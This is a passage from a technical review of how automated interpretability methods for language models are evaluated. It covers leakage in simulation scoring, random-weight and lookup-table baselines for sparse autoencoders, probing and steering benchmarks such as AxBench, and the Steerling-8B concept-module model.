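The rule in the last row works because the published files list each unit's five most activating passages first. GPT-4, which produced the 0.160 result, did not have access to this order.

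The result for the centre token is less certain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version was used. If the software had placed the negative marks at random, the rule would score 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the language models' scores. The number of marks doesn't depend on which version was used.

The rules show that a scorer could cheat, but not that the language models did. The centre-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 examples per scorer, so only these could show whether a model was relying on it. The language models judged 14 or 15 of them correctly. Sixteen examples are too few to rule out some reliance on the marks, and the models did tend to be more accurate on features where the rule based on the number of marks worked well.

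Chen also trained a small scorer to see how much it could learn from the flawed data. It predicted where features are active with a correlation of 0.526, but kept only 12% of that score when given a blank description. The scorer had never seen a blank description in training, so the drop could reflect either reliance on the descriptions or failure on an unfamiliar input, as happens with image classifiers when a deletion test blacks out part of a photograph. Chen therefore trained the same scorer again with every description left blank, and it reached 0.438, or 83% of the full score. A blank-description control can be badly misleading unless the scorer has been trained on blank descriptions.

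To remove the position clue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random place in each. Always guessing the best fixed position then scored 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a set of given answers, scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. So both models use the descriptions, and shuffled descriptions give a meaningful zero point.

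Jev's scores on the original snippets were higher, at 0.478, but they ranked the 49 features in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73). Old scores may therefore still be somewhat useful for ranking descriptions within one dataset, but they are much less useful for comparing two models whose tests were built differently.

### Networks with random weights

Descriptions of an untrained network's features shouldn't count as discoveries about what it learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions with fuzzing tests.

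Scores for trained and random networks were very similar in the larger models, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding in a trained network with new random noise every time the word appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance. This is also mild evidence that the scorer wasn't relying only on the marks, since regularities in how the software places them should have raised scores in the noise control too.

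The noise control suggests why random networks do so well. Even with random weights, a network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "the" and little else, which "the word 'the'" describes accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens and found that the spread grew in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones.

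The fuzzing score measures how well a description fits a feature, so its results for the random networks are correct. But a high average isn't evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned.

A much older baseline, the lookup table, tests for the same kind of simple feature. Bills et al. compared their descriptions with one. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains that the table stores a unit's average activity on each token and predicts that value whenever the token appears again. If a unit is active on "bank" in every context, the table predicts its activity perfectly. But if the unit is active only when "bank" means the side of a river, the table still predicts the same value for both meanings, and a good description can do better. A description that predicts no better than the table shows little beyond which words activate the unit.

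Two studies from 2026 add to these doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the language model intact but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. When classifiers could use five features at a time, the frozen versions did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that the choice of text, sampling method, describing model and prompt together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design. Published comparisons between autoencoder designs could therefore mostly reflect differences in how researchers ran the tests.

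### Probes and differences in means

Another way to evaluate features is to test whether they help with a practical task. A common task is probing, where a simple classifier is trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a headline made the front page. An autoencoder can't add information to the activations, but it could arrange the information so that a classifier needs less data.

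In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes/no datasets. They trained five kinds of classifier directly on the activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, a tree ensemble and a small neural network. They also trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

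With so many autoencoders available, one of them will beat the ordinary methods on some test by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing methods as a practitioner must, before seeing the test results. They chose the best of the five ordinary methods on separate validation data and recorded its test score, then repeated this with the autoencoder classifiers as extra options. With plenty of data, an autoencoder classifier was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding the autoencoder classifiers also didn't help on average when data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, a plain logistic regression also did better than an autoencoder classifier when training labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

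Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on two jobs, using concepts taken from existing feature descriptions. Detection means telling texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Steering means changing the activations so that the model works the concept into its answer. One of the simplest methods is the difference in means,

w = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

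which detects the concept through the dot product of w with new activations and steers by adding a multiple of w to them. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. For steering, a language model rated whether the answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, which gives an overall score from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
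|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The two autoencoder rows show how much a bad description can reduce detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used 144 labelled texts to choose a feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoder usually had a feature that tracked the concept, but the description matching that concept belonged to a different feature. Wu and colleagues say that the autoencoders' poor results are partly due to the quality of the descriptions.

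The word-count classifier uses nothing from inside the model, and it did about as well as the best-chosen autoencoder features. It serves as a baseline, as BM25 does in tests of similar training examples. If counting words is nearly enough to pass the detection test, passing it is weak evidence about what the model represents. Steering is a better test of that because it requires changing the model's behaviour. The methods rank differently on steering, where the linear probe did worse than the autoencoder despite being almost the best detector.

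### Replies from the autoencoders' defenders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels made *AxBench*'s test of autoencoders unfair. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Steering with these features scored close to the *AxBench* result for LoRA, a form of further training that takes relatively little compute, but below prompting. They also object that prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow instructions.

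This supports the view that labels were a large part of the problem. It is weaker evidence that autoencoders match LoRA, because LoRA was scored on the original *AxBench* concepts. Prompting also did better on the new labels than on the old ones, so the new concepts were probably easier. A fair comparison would test LoRA on the new concepts too. Jørgensen and Hansen selected features partly for signs that they could steer the model, so the results apply to the best features, not typical ones.

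*Position* (2025) argues instead that the negative results all come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, whereas autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A difference in means needs examples with and without the concept, so it can't suggest a new one. That is an advantage for autoencoders, but it also needs to be tested against a baseline. A researcher could group similar texts with a clustering method, or have a language model read them and propose what they have in common, and then check whether the autoencoder found any concepts these simpler methods missed.

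### Language models built to be interpretable

Developers can build concepts into a model instead of searching for them once it is finished. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from the company Guide Labs. They assembled a library of over 33,000 concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. They then placed a concept module between the main network and the final layer, which scores each possible next token.

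The module makes the final score a sum of contributions from named concepts and a remainder. For example, the word "goal" might score 5, with 3 from "football", 1.5 from "competition" and 0.5 from the remainder. The sum is exact, as in a linear model, but the main network determines how strongly "football" is present, and that computation is as opaque as in any other language model. Similarly, in a nearest-neighbour vote over embeddings, anyone can check the count but not the distances.

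Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with ordinary models in two ways. First, its average score on standard benchmarks is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. These models also differ from it in data and design, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. Second, in a series of smaller experiments that isolate this effect better, they trained the same networks with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale.

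Prediction error and benchmark scores can be used to compare Steerling with an ordinary language model such as Llama, but the interpretability scores cannot, because an ordinary model has no concept module to measure. These scores can show that a large Steerling is more interpretable than a small one. Madsen and colleagues report that larger Steerling models predict concepts more accurately, separate named from unnamed content more cleanly, send more of each prediction through the concepts, and match the concepts more closely to their labels. Part of this improvement is expected, because the models are trained to predict the concepts, and larger models generally do better at what they are trained to do.

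Deletion tests could be run on both kinds of model, but the comparison wouldn't be fair. Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked tokens, so it was trained on texts with missing words, while a model trained only to predict the next token may not have been.

The simulation test is a better candidate. A scorer could read the name of a Steerling concept, or the description of an autoencoder feature from an ordinary model of the same size, and guess where that concept or feature is active. Both models would be tested on the same randomly cut passages, and each model's score with shuffled descriptions would be its zero point. The evaluator would also have to report how much of each model's output passes through the described parts, because a model could score very well on a few well-named concepts while most of its predictions came from parts without descriptions.
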